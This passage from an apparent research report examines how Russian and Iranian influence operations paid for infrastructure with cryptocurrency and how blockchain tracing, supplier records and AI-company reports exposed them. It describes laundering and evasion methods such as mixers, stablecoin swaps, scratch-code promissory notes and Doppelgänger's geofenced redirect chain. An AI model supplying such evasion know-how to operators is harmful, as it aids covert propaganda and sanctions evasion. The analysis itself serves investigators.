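Data from seized services offer the most direct check on commercial products, because a product's attributions can be compared with the service's own records rather than with another company's software. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's attributions with records from the mixer BestMixer and the darknet markets Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. But these were large services, and a freelancer who receives one payment a month gives analysts far fewer transactions to learn from, so accuracy on a darknet market can't be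 assumed to hold for a small payroll.

### The Sterlingov case

The dispute over error rates reached a court in Washington when prosecutors tried Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, a mixing service. They relied on Reactor, Chainalysis's tracing software. Under American rules of evidence, a judge must find that an expert's method is probably reliable before a jury may hear the results.

Schwinger (2024), in *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test*, describes three techniques behind the software's clusters:

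- the common-input rule, which American courts call "co-spend"
- behavioural patterns, meaning that a large service builds its transactions in a recognisable way, for instance with an unusual time setting
- outside intelligence, such as leaked data, court documents and addresses that exchanges share.

Sterlingov's lawyers called the software "junk science" because it had no known error rate and nobody had peer-reviewed it. Their expert, Jonelle Still of the rival company CipherTrace, argued that Chainalysis's attributions were "unverifiable" (Fortune, 2024) and pointed out that no standards body oversees the industry. But she agreed that the common-input rule was highly reliable and called only the behavioural patterns "error-prone". The judge, Randolph Moss, gave that criticism little weight because CipherTrace was developing a competing version of the technique.

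The defence also asked for the software's source code. Chainalysis (2023) refused, citing trade secrets, and argued that the code was unnecessary because any expert could reproduce the clusters from the public ledger. A passage of the court's reasoning on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy describes another reason for secrecy, a "cat-and-mouse game" in which each disclosure of clustering methods helps people evade them.

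In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), Moss accepted that Chainalysis did not collect an error rate centrally and that some of its techniques had not been peer reviewed. He still found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, conservative. A jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024. The federal appeals court in Washington later upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

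The evidence that persuaded the judge was better as support for this particular case than as a measurement of the software's accuracy. One government expert testified that she knew of no "single false positive" from the software. That is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed and reported the mistakes, and people whose addresses are put in the wrong cluster often never find out. The FBI had also made undercover transactions with the mixer and identified five of its addresses by hand. Reactor had found four of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%. This comparison gives no information about false positives, since all five addresses really were the mixer's.

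CipherTrace's software and the defence's own analysis also largely confirmed the results. This agreement is good evidence against a programming error in Reactor, but much weaker evidence against a flaw in the common-input rule. Reactor and CipherTrace's software both use that rule, so an undetected joint transaction could mislead them in the same way.

Even with a perfect map of the mixer's addresses, prosecutors would still have needed evidence connecting Sterlingov to the mixer. His lawyer Tor Ekeland maintained before the trial that no evidence showed he had ever operated it, according to Accounting Today's *Wall Street backed crypto tracer under attack ahead of trial*. The jury disagreed after hearing the whole case.

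### When the target is rare

Even a very accurate tool produces mostly false hits if it searches a large population for something rare. Suppose an investigator scans one million addresses, of which 100 belong to a covert operation. The tool flags 99% of the operation's addresses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would then flag 99 addresses that belong to the operation and about 1,000 that don't.

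| | The operation's addresses | Other people's addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned | 100 | 999,900 |
| Flagged | 99 | about 1,000 |

The tool has now flagged about 1,100 addresses, but only 9% of them belong to the operation. Calling the tool "99% accurate" would correctly describe its detection rate, but about ten in eleven accusations based on its flags would be wrong.

A flag is much more likely to be correct if the investigator starts from a lead. Suppose a leaked receipt identifies a paymaster's wallet that has paid 1,000 addresses, and 100 of them belong to the operation. The same tool would find 99 of those and wrongly flag about one of the other 900. The improvement comes from the starting group, in which one address in ten belongs to the operation instead of one in ten thousand.

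A second, unrelated piece of evidence also helps. In the example of the million addresses, payment dates might match the campaign's publication dates for 80% of the operation's addresses but only 1% of the others. About 79 true hits and ten false ones would then remain, so almost nine in ten would be right. This calculation works only if the errors in the two pieces of evidence are independent. Running the same addresses through another company's software wouldn't meet that condition, for the reason that came up in the Sterlingov case.

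The 0.1% in this example does not come from any published figure. Meiklejohn's 0.17% is the share of change labels that later behaviour contradicted, not the share of innocent addresses that a tool attributes to an operation. In practice, false matches also occur in groups, because one bad merge can wrongly attribute all of a shop's customers, or an entire exchange, to the operation.

A criminal court can catch mistakes in blockchain analysis through tools such as subpoenas and cross-examination. A newspaper or research group that names a supposed agent has far fewer ways to catch them, and the accused person may lose work long before a correction appears. A flagged address is best treated as a reason to look further. Before publishing, an accuser should have evidence from outside the ledger, such as a chat message, an invoice or a domain receipt, that ties the address to the person and the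 payment to the work.

The purpose of a payment also needs proof. Someone who sold an operator a second-hand laptop may have been paid from the same wallet as the writers, and a freelancer several steps from the sponsor may not have known who was paying. If the addresses were clustered correctly, the ledger can support the claim that a person received three payments from an address that also paid for the website, but it can't by itself support the claim that the person works for Russian intelligence.

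Accusers can also publish the addresses, the transactions and the rule used to group the addresses, so that anyone can repeat the grouping. Chainalysis told the court this was possible with its own clusters. Labels based on a company's private intelligence can't be checked this way, and an accuser who relies on one should find out what evidence supports it before publishing a name.

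## Cryptocurrency payments in known influence operations

Investigators have published details of cryptocurrency payments in only a few state-backed influence operations. In most of these cases, they already had emails, business records or leaked files and used the blockchain to follow up a lead. Few of the operations relied on AI, but they paid for things AI content producers also need, such as domains, servers and people willing to post.

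### The GRU and DCLeaks

In July 2018 American prosecutors indicted officers of the GRU for hacking Democratic Party organisations in 2016 and leaking what they stole. According to the U.S. Department of Justice (2018), the officers laundered more than $95,000, mainly in bitcoin, to pay for servers, domains and other infrastructure. They mined some of the bitcoin, earning new coins by lending computing power to the network, so no seller could identify them. They got the rest through peer-to-peer exchanges, prepaid cards and brokers.

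The officers used the mined coins to pay a Romanian company to register dcleaks.com, the site that published stolen documents, under the name of Carrie Feehan, a fictitious New Yorker. With funds from another address, they bought a VPN account that they later used to log into the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0", a supposed lone hacker. They spent the rest of the funds at that address on the server that hosted dcleaks.com. The ledger therefore helped connect Guccifer 2.0 to the website.

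Emails made it possible to identify GRU payments on the bitcoin ledger. One GRU email account received hundreds of payment requests, including an instruction in February 2016 to send "exactly 0.026043 bitcoin" to a particular address. A matching transaction appeared on the ledger shortly afterwards. Anyone with the email could find that payment, but without it the entry looked like any other transfer between two addresses. The defendants have not stood trial, so no court has tested these allegations.

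### Doppelgänger's domains

The Social Design Agency's Doppelgänger campaign paid for much of its infrastructure in cryptocurrency. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), an FBI agent's case for seizing 32 of the campaign's domains, traces the payments back from the companies that sold them. The buyers had used swap services and mixing to hide the money's origin, but commercial tracing software grouped the source wallets into one cluster, and the FBI found that an account at a single exchange had funded it.

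The exchange handed over the account holder's Russian identity documents. When American investigators interviewed the man, whom the affidavit calls Konstantin, he said he was a "point to point" exchanger who had no direct contact with the people whose money he moved. The tracing therefore led only to a broker who could not name the customer.

The prosecutors' money-laundering theory required funds to enter the United States from abroad to promote a sanctions violation, and a broker operating from Russia was good evidence of that. The prosecutors did not need the payer's name, because the firm's own documents and the records of American companies had already tied the campaign to the Kremlin.

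The FBI found a more promising lead in credit card payments. One false persona bought domains from the registrar GoDaddy with cards that American banks had issued to a US company with staff in Russia. The FBI agent concluded that the persona had either sent that company money from Russia or paid off the cards with Russian funds.

The affidavit lists 19 cryptocurrency deposits, totalling about $2,400, by five of the campaign's accounts at the registrar Namecheap between February 2023 and July 2024. The accounts used the deposits to lease and run 14 domains.

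### Wallets on a sanctions list

When the US Treasury sanctioned Ilya Gambashidze, the agency's founder, in March 2024, it listed cryptocurrency addresses that it attributed to him. TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, examined two of them on the Tron network in *US Treasury Sanctions Russian Actors In Connection with Disinformation Campaign*. One had been active since April 2022 and had received most of its money from Garantex, a Russian exchange under sanctions. The other was active only in February and March 2024, and most of its money came from a wallet that probably belonged to another exchange.

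TRM followed several payments from the older address through a service that converted stablecoins into bitcoin. One reached a wallet that had paid an American payment processor. TRM calls this "a potential method of paying for internet infrastructure". That is a reasonable guess, but a processor serves many merchants, so the transfer alone doesn't identify the purchase.

The EU had sanctioned Gambashidze and his firm eight months earlier, so the operation was already public when the Treasury listed the cryptocurrency addresses. The listing let exchanges block the addresses and gave researchers a place to start. Readers have to take the Treasury's word that the addresses are his.

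### Donations to pro-Kremlin outlets

Outlets that ask for donations publish their cryptocurrency addresses, so outsiders can add up what they receive. The Record's *Pro-Russia groups raise $2.2 million in cryptocurrency to fund war* reports that Chainalysis traced the $2.2 million to 54 groups, which spent it mainly on propaganda websites and military equipment. Romero-Vicente, a researcher at EU DisinfoLab, found that individual disinformation sites had raised from a few euros to, in one exceptional case, two million.

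These totals don't measure state funding, because a private supporter and an intelligence officer can give to the same address, and the ledger doesn't show which of them sent a payment. Public appeals for donations may even indicate that an outlet needs money its government isn't providing.

### Moldova and the Shor network

The largest documented case comes from Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025 and involves Ilan Shor, an oligarch who fled the country, was convicted over the theft of $1 billion from its banks and now lives in Russia. Rowley, Rosca and Zamosteanu report in *UK helped detect Russian tycoon's $107M crypto war chest* that a joint Moldovan-British government operation exposed and disrupted a stablecoin fund of about $100 million before the vote. Prosecutors are using the findings in at least four cases.

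Published figures for the fund differ slightly. *The Financial Architecture of Election Interference* (Smith, 2026) quotes President Maia Sandu as saying that one wallet "held over €100 million" for troll farms, fake media, protests and vote-buying. That was about $116 million at the exchange rate of the time, more than the $107 million other sources report. Sandu did not say how much went to each purpose, so the amount spent on content is unknown.

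Shor's network adopted cryptocurrency after other routes became difficult. In 2024 it paid most activists through accounts at Promsvyazbank, a sanctioned Russian state bank, but they could withdraw the money only in Transnistria, Moldova's breakaway region. The network also smuggled cash across the border. By 2025 it also offered digital payments.

A reporter from the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă joined one part of the network, InfoLider, under a false name. Its members posted political messages on Facebook and TikTok to a monthly quota. Ziarul de Gardă's *Kremlin's Digital Army (II)* reports pay of 600 to 3,000 lei a month, sent in roubles through PSB, euros to Moldovan bank cards, or cryptocurrency. The reporter received 70 USDT, the dollar stablecoin issued by Tether, in July 2025 and 60 USDT in September. The newspaper tried but failed to identify the sender from the transfer. Its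 evidence of who was paying came from recruiters' messages and group calls, where one organiser said InfoLider shared its accounting with Shor's political bloc.

InfoLider had just over 200 members. Paying 200 of them the top rate would have cost 600,000 lei, or about $35,000, a month. A fund of $107 million could have covered that for more than 250 years, so paid posting can have accounted for very little of it.

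### A7 and the rouble stablecoin

Shor owns 51% of A7, a Russian company that moves money across borders for businesses cut off from Western banks, and PSB owns the rest. The EU sanctioned A7 in July 2025 for sending money to Moldovan voters, while Russia denied meddling, according to Reuters' *EU-sanctioned Russian payments firm A7 tells clients not to worry* (2025).

A7's affiliate in Kyrgyzstan issues A7A5, a stablecoin that it says is backed by roubles at PSB. Smith explains how someone in Russia could use it to pay a person abroad:

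1. The payer buys A7A5 with roubles.
2. When a payment is due, the payer swaps the A7A5 for USDT on a decentralised exchange, a program that trades tokens without a company holding customers' money.
3. The payer sends the USDT to the recipient, who quickly turns it into cash or back into A7A5.

The payer uses the detour to hold USDT as briefly as possible, because Tether can freeze it. A wallet holding $100 million in stablecoins is hard to reconcile with this caution, unless no Western issuer could freeze the coins.

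Smith found that the network made its election payments in USDT and other established cryptocurrencies, never in the rouble coin A7A5. The Centre for Information Resilience's *A7A5* had warned that the coin might finance political interference because it shared digital infrastructure with Shor's earlier campaigns. A7A5 could still have supplied roubles at an earlier stage, but Smith acknowledges that outsiders can't see the accounts of A7 or Shor's political organisation. The claim that A7's profits fund interference is therefore a plausible inference.

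Most of A7's business is trade. Lawfare reports Shor's claim that it handled more than 7 trillion roubles, about $86 billion, in less than a year. The entire Moldovan fund would be about an eighth of one per cent of that. Transaction volume on the public ledger overstates how much A7A5 is used. TRM Labs' *The A7 Leaks* puts the coin's volume at more than $166 billion but attributes about $35 billion to circular transfers among A7 and related parties.

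Leaked files helped analysts identify A7's wallets and attribute past transactions to it. reddogsecurity's *I Wasn't Looking for This* traces the files to a hack of two Shor companies on 3 September 2025. Nobody has established who was responsible, though it may have been a government trying to stop Russian interference. United24 Media's *Moldova's Fugitive Oligarch Ilan Shor Exposed Running $8 Billion Crypto Network* reports that the tracing company Elliptic used the files to examine A7 wallets that had processed at least $8 billion in stablecoins since early 2024. One leaked chat concerned a request for $2 million tied to Maria Albot, a Shor ally under EU sanctions. Most of the $8 billion had no demonstrated connection to politics.

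### How much influence spending is in cryptocurrency

Payments through banks and ordinary contracts provide a rough comparison, although the documented cases differ greatly in size and purpose.

| Operation | Documented sum | How the money moved |
|---|---|---|
| GRU infrastructure, 2015–2016 | Over $95,000 | Mainly bitcoin |
| Five Doppelgänger accounts, 2023–2024 | About $2,400 | Bitcoin |
| Shor's Moldovan fund, 2025 | About $100–107 million | Stablecoins |
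| CopyCop, one receipt from 2022 | 108,000 roubles (about €1,500) | Rouble transfer |
| Tenet Media, 2023–2024 | About $9.7 million | Bank transfers from shell companies |
| Clock Tower X, 2025–2026 | $40.5–46.5 million in orders | Declared commercial contract |

The evidence does not allow an estimate of cryptocurrency's share of influence operation funding, because the result depends on a single Moldovan fund. Cryptocurrency makes up about two-thirds of the money in this table with that fund included and about 0.2% without it. Much of the fund was apparently meant for buying votes and staging protests.

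The table also omits most conventional spending. Veridica's *The shadow factory of influence* describes a salaried Russian apparatus aimed at Moldova, including a monitoring department of 27 people who each earned 46,000 roubles a month, a total payroll of about 1.2 million roubles a month. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Firms linked to Roman Abramovich revealed to be funding fugitive Moldovan fraudster* (2026) found that companies linked to two Russian oligarchs, Abramovich and Arkady Rotenberg, were funding Shor's political activities. Sandu has estimated that Russia spent the equivalent of 1% of Moldova's GDP on the 2024 elections, which would be roughly $180 million. Her estimate isn't comparable with the 2025 fund because it concerns a different campaign and covers much more than content.

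Researchers are also more likely to find some kinds of payment than others. Romero-Vicente could track cryptocurrency donations but considered it virtually impossible to learn what the same sites had received by bank transfer or PayPal. Prosecutors can obtain bank records, which is how they documented Tenet's income, but both methods may miss cash. In the documented cases, Russian operators used cryptocurrency for infrastructure and small fees, while the known large payments for content itself went through banks and companies.

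### Small payments on a permanent record

Domain purchases made with bitcoin are hard to identify on the public ledger. In February 2023 a Doppelgänger account sent Namecheap bitcoin worth $60.46, received $60 in credit, and spent $53.12 on three domains and a website management subscription, so searching the ledger for the purchase price would not have found the payment. The account's next two top-ups came from different Bitcoin addresses. The account paid through BitPay, which processes bitcoin payments for many merchants, and the FBI needed records from both BitPay and Namecheap to match the transfers to the domains.

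Payments for access to an AI model would be at least as hard to recognise, since many customers pay the same subscription price. A payment card can also separate the cryptocurrency from the purchase. A7A5's promoters launched a virtual card, Stablepay, which customers could top up with the coin and use for services such as ChatGPT. The ledger would record the top-up, but the AI company would see only a card payment. Smith reports that the card has been unreliable and has struggled to attract users, and no published case shows an influence operation using it. The FBI used company records to find the OpenAI accounts that Doppelgänger had bought.

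Freelancers' fees have the same problem, since a transfer of 70 USDT could as easily be a gift as a wage.

Cryptocurrency transactions stay on record, however. If Moldovan police seize the phone of whoever paid the Ziarul de Gardă reporter, they can look for other payments from the same wallet, including any to people who have deleted their messages. Smuggled banknotes leave no such record once spent. TRM could examine Gambashidze's older address back to April 2022 because its transactions were still on record when the Treasury named the address two years later.

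A7 offers a way around this permanent record with paper promissory notes that carry scratch-off codes. Holders can pass the notes on up to three times and redeem them for cash in cities such as Dubai and Istanbul. Smith describes the notes as working outside the blockchain, so a public ledger need not record who held them before redemption.

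## What AI companies, web hosts and domain registrars know about operators

An operator who pays in mined bitcoin or cash still has to open accounts with suppliers, which keep customer records whether or not the operator declares anything. In 2026 such records exposed two dubious research institutes and seven invented journalists. The records revealed more about the people doing the work than about who was paying them.

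### Who holds the records

| Record | Holder | Who else can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers, login addresses, payment details | AI company | Police with a legal order; others if the company shares its findings |
| Server customer's name, payments and login addresses | Web host or a reseller | Police with a legal order |
| Domain buyer's name, email address and telephone number | Registrar, registry or proxy service | Police and others with an accepted legal reason |

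AI companies have the most revealing records because they can read a customer's instructions to write an article, while a web host can see that the customer rents a server. American investigators can generally get a customer's name, login IP addresses and payment method with a subpoena, but they need a warrant to read the content. The company needs neither to review accounts that seem to break its rules, close them and publish what it finds.

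Finding operators' accounts is hard. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that can be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a very small team at OpenAI checks millions of ChatGPT messages and has fallen behind on the disturbing ones. Propagandists who only ask for translations are probably easier to miss than users who send disturbing messages.

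Web hosts often sell capacity to firms that resell it, so the company that owns the machine may know only the reseller. Police used to have to go through another country's authorities to get records from a host there. The EU's e-evidence regulation, which applies from 18 August 2026, lets them send an order for data directly to a provider in another member state, which normally has ten days to comply. The regulation covers only criminal cases, so reporters cannot use it, and neither can officials when the propaganda breaks no law.

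Domain buyers give their details to the registrar that sells them the name. Most of these details were once public, but registrars have hidden personal details since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. NIS2, the EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, requires registrars and registries (the bodies that run endings such as .fr) to keep each buyer's name, email address and telephone number and to have procedures for checking them. The duty extends to proxy services, which register a domain in their own name to shield the customer. According to the directive's preamble, all these organisations should verify at least one means of contact, which could be a throwaway email account.

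Under NIS2, registrars must publish data that isn't personal, such as a company's name, and answer justified requests for the rest within 72 hours. The preamble lists public authorities and cybersecurity response teams as examples of who may ask, so a journalist would need another legal basis. The European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 member states in May 2025, seven months after the deadline for adopting the rules, and Germany's law took effect that December.

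### Dark Clark

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had closed. OpenAI called the Russian group "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unnamed superior. The reports described the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and had an invented leader, Mia Clark. The operators discussed wage scales and whom to hire and fire (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*). OpenAI concluded that they probably ran the center rather than just working for it or observing it.

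The center's staff in Latin America apparently didn't know this. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that they did their research in good faith and that much of what the center published was their own work. Dark Clark was therefore only partly an AI content operation, though its operators did use ChatGPT for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. In May the group released a fake recording in which a water company employee claimed that Bolivia's government was about to cut off water to La Paz, and the government had to deny it.

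In the most successful stunt, the operators claimed to have emailed schools in May 2026 while posing as the education authority in Lima. They said the email told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) cites a Peruvian news report that one such event took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

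OpenAI rated Dark Clark category five on the six-category Breakout Scale, the highest rating it has given. According to NPR, Dark Clark counted as the widest-reaching operation OpenAI had found because of the politician's response. Johnson also mentions the fact-checks and official denials. The rating reflects the story's unusual spread from Lima to Warsaw, but one politician's remark is weak evidence of its effect on the public.

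The operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that their claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value". The Social Design Agency's managers had the same incentive to impress whoever approved the funding. Internal reports are therefore much better evidence of who gives the orders than of their effects.

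OpenAI didn't attribute Dark Clark to any Russian agency. Its main clue was that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Politology, also known as La Compania, is reportedly a successor to the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, who led the Wagner mercenary group. The operators may have been looking up their own employer, but a rival contractor might follow Politology just as closely.

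### Bogus Bylines

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long English articles about the US-Iran war and to write pitches to editors from seven invented journalists. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Antoniuk notes that the company named none of the outlets, but reporters traced some. NPR found one of the invented journalists on the community pages of Daily Kos, an American site where anyone can post. NPR also cites NBC News, which counted at least 21 articles by four of them in the London-based Middle East Monitor.

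Anyone can check that those bylines appeared. Only OpenAI has the prompts, so outsiders can't confirm that accounts in Iran prepared the articles.

OpenAI rated the articles at category four and the operators' mass-produced social media comments at category two. The earliest article dates from July 2025, 15 months before the public learned of the campaign. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. A contractor's ChatGPT account would not show instructions that a client gave by telephone.

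A contractor's other work can at least show what kind of business it is. In an earlier Russian case, OpenAI (2025) found that the accounts promoting a brand called Newstop Africa had also made advertisements for Russian companies and for unlicensed online gambling, which suggested that the operator was a marketing firm.

Operators also use chatbots for their paperwork. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas and had ChatGPT polish work reports. Those reports revealed the precautions the operators took against detection. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the Dark Clark operators, like many people, had used AI as a shortcut, and that "it helped get them caught".

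### The International Burke Institute

A few accounts can also connect channels that look unrelated from outside. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) began with some AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that presented Russia favorably.

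OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies, including a paper on migration that the site credited to an Australian professor of food science. Another page called Germany's former government "the Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for traffic light, the usual nickname for that coalition, so the text was probably machine-translated.

The institute listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as affiliates. None of them had heard of the institute, according to *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt's article for the council. The article's summary says the operation used ChatGPT to build the institute, but OpenAI says its models wrote posts and comments promoting the site, not the articles or country reports.

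The prompts still contained evidence that was missing from the website. The operators wrote them in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of that in its English. One operator had also generated logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity. Readers of the German channel, "Lahme Ente" (lame duck), had no way of knowing that it shared an operator with "American Observer".

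OpenAI passed its findings to Meta, which then disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on genuine academic sites. Meta's findings give OpenAI's account some independent support, though Meta's investigation started from OpenAI's lead.

The operation reached few people, and OpenAI put it at the lower end of category three. Real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, but OpenAI could not work out how they were connected to the operators in Russia. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed Le Monde's report on the case. It was still publishing on its website in early September, because OpenAI can close ChatGPT accounts but cannot shut down a website.

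### Doppelgänger's four steps to a fake page

Hosting records are useful when an operation needs many servers, as the Social Design Agency's Doppelgänger campaign did. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that does digital forensics, mapped them in 2024. Bernhard, Hock and Thust, in *Inside Doppelganger*, used its analysis to follow one link to a fake article from the magazine Der Spiegel:

1. Bots on X and Facebook posted a link to a throwaway domain. A London company called TNSecurity hosted hundreds of these.
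2. The throwaway domain sent the visitor to one of a smaller set, about a tenth as many, most of them with a British and an American host.
3. Those sent the visitor to one of four domains in Finland, on servers of the German company Hetzner. Software from an Estonian firm checked which country the visitor was in.
4. Visitors in Germany saw the fake Spiegel page, which was on a server of Shinjiru, a Malaysian host. Everyone else saw a random site.

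The platforms kept blocking the throwaway domains, which cost little to replace, while the valuable pages stayed hidden. Every visitor had to pass through the four Finnish domains, so closing one Hetzner customer's account would have stopped the whole campaign until the operators set up another route.

The companies along the route said they knew nothing about this. Joseph Hofmann, whose German firm Aurologic carried some of the traffic, traced the link in front of the reporters and said, "Oh, that actually leads to us." He told them he isn't allowed to look through customers' data and was waiting for the authorities to contact him. Hetzner replied that its customer wasn't under sanctions and that it knew of no link to anyone who was.

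Both answers could be honest, because a host's customer may be a reseller or a shell company. TNSecurity's entry in the British company register named an 18-year-old Latvian woman. The reporters couldn't reach her, and she may really be from Russia. Even a host with an accurate customer file might have found only her name.

Governments had less excuse for not acting. An early version of Qurium's findings had been circulating since the spring among officials in at least two EU countries, including officials at the German foreign and interior ministries. When reporters asked about possible sanctions violations, some authorities referred them to one another. Estonia's enforcement agency said it had not yet looked closely at the network's structure.

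### Matching websites in Armenia

Investigators can link websites without private records by comparing what the sites expose to every visitor. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, and the Armenian news outlet CivilNet did this for sites that spread Storm-1516's stories about Armenia. DFRLab published its report, *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections*, on 29 July 2026, after the June vote.

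Old domain records show that two of the sites, armeniadaily.am and dailyarmenia.am, once belonged to an Armenian news company and a travel agency, but those ownership records stop in 2019. In October and November 2025, new owners registered both domains through the same proxy service. The new sites were 86% alike in page structure, while unrelated sites usually score below 50%.

The operators had otherwise been careful, and the dozen or so sites in this group shared no advertising accounts, internet addresses or security certificates. Four had at some point used Shinjiru, the Malaysian host in the Doppelgänger chain, but DFRLab gives this little weight because unrelated customers often share a commercial host.

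A second group of 18 Armenian-language sites was easier to connect. Their images all had short random names built from the same unusual subset of letters and digits. DFRLab checked 43 other Armenian outlets and did not find the pattern on any of them. On 13 May, 15 of the 18 sites received an identical image file within about 45 minutes, and none of them used the old naming pattern after that date. This suggests that one publishing system fed all 18.

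The same tests found no common operator behind the established Turkish outlets that had carried some of the stories, so the method doesn't find a network in every set of sites. DFRLab states that the technical analysis alone doesn't link either group to Storm-1516 or to a named operator, although other researchers had made that link for the sites DFRLab selected.

The proxy service presumably knows more about who bought the two Armenian domains, or at least who paid for them. NIS2 would help with the study's French sites because the .fr registry is in the EU, but Armenia's registry is not.

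### Unlogged models and unpublished findings

AI companies have account evidence only on operators who use their models. If OpenAI closes an operator's account, the operator can switch to an open-weight model on a private server, as CopyCop apparently has, and careful operators may never have opened an account. Published cases therefore probably overrepresent careless operators.

OpenAI says it has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years. Nobody outside the company can tell whether that is most of the operations on its service or a small fraction. Publication is voluntary, so a company could withhold a case that is embarrassing or that involves a government it wants as a customer. Brandt argues that AI companies should publish threat reports routinely, as social media companies have learned to do. Regular reports would make unexplained gaps easier to notice, though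 the companies would still choose what to include.

Another problem is that outside researchers can't check what AI companies report about prompts, because the prompts are private. By contrast, researchers can test a redirect that Qurium describes or an image name that DFRLab reports, as long as the page or an archived copy survives. AI companies could let vetted researchers inspect a sample of the accounts behind each report, with bystanders' details removed, or give rival firms enough information to look for the same operators, as OpenAI did with Meta.

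### Fewer American officials to warn

OpenAI says it shared its findings on both October cases with the relevant authorities. The United States has fewer such authorities than it used to. The FBI task force closed in February 2025, and the State Department shut its office for countering foreign information manipulation that April. In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced that it would fold its Foreign Malign Influence Center into other units. The administration defended such cuts by arguing that the work had led to censorship of Americans.

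Three weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that federal cooperation with states and industry was weakening, while AI made deceptive messages cheaper to produce and spread. The article's accounts come from people inside the system and don't measure how many warnings failed to reach their intended recipients. But a company can see only its own service, so it needs someone who can combine its leads with intelligence and bank records. Private researchers can't do this alone because they can't subpoena the records.

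Capacity is also no guarantee of action, as the German ministries showed in 2024.

### Identity checks and anonymous writers

Governments could require suppliers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify foreign customers and the beneficial owners behind them. The rule would cover firms that rent out raw computing power but not chatbot subscriptions. It would also require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, and the department had not issued a final rule by the middle of that year.

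Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations for a government-issued ID before they can use certain advanced models in their own software. China's rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify their users' real identities.

Identity checks would have exposed less than expected in the known cases. The cryptocurrency exchange in the Doppelgänger case had its customer's identity documents, but he was only a broker. A state can also find people willing to lend their names. The checks would still be of some use because they make operations harder to run and give investigators a real person to question.

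Passport checks would burden other users more than state-backed operators. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so a Russian critic of the war has to use a VPN, just as the Dark Clark operators did. A passport check would shut that critic out, while an intelligence agency could hire someone abroad to pass it. Hidden domain registration is also weak evidence of guilt, since several of the established Turkish outlets that DFRLab examined had registered their domains through privacy services.

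From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services. A similar theft could be far more dangerous for dissidents than it was for most of those users. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in 2012, finding no evidence that it had much reduced illegal posts.

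Identity checks on bulk customers would do less harm than checks on everyone. A blogger needs only one domain, whereas CopyCop's operators registered 35 American sites in one day. A registrar could ask for proof of identity from customers who buy more than, say, 20 domains a month, keep it private and release it only on a court order. Operators would respond by splitting their purchases across accounts, as Doppelgänger already did at Namecheap, so registrars would also have to look for accounts that share a login address or payment source.

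## How foreign-agent laws affect independent media

Foreign-agent laws can harm newsrooms because officials decide whom to list, and a listing can drive away advertisers, sources and donors. Identity checks, by contrast, put independent writers at risk mainly when somebody steals the records. Russia has gone furthest with foreign-agent laws. Its government has defended its law by pointing to FARA, and Georgia's government has since defended its own law the same way.

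### Russia's move from foreign money to "foreign influence"

Russia passed its foreign-agent law in 2012, after protests against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. It first applied to non-profit groups that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity". Unlike FARA, it presumed that any foreign support, however small, meant foreign control, according to the encyclopedia article *Russian foreign agent law*. Parliament extended the law to foreign media in November 2017, within weeks of RT's American producer registering under FARA, and to individuals two years later.

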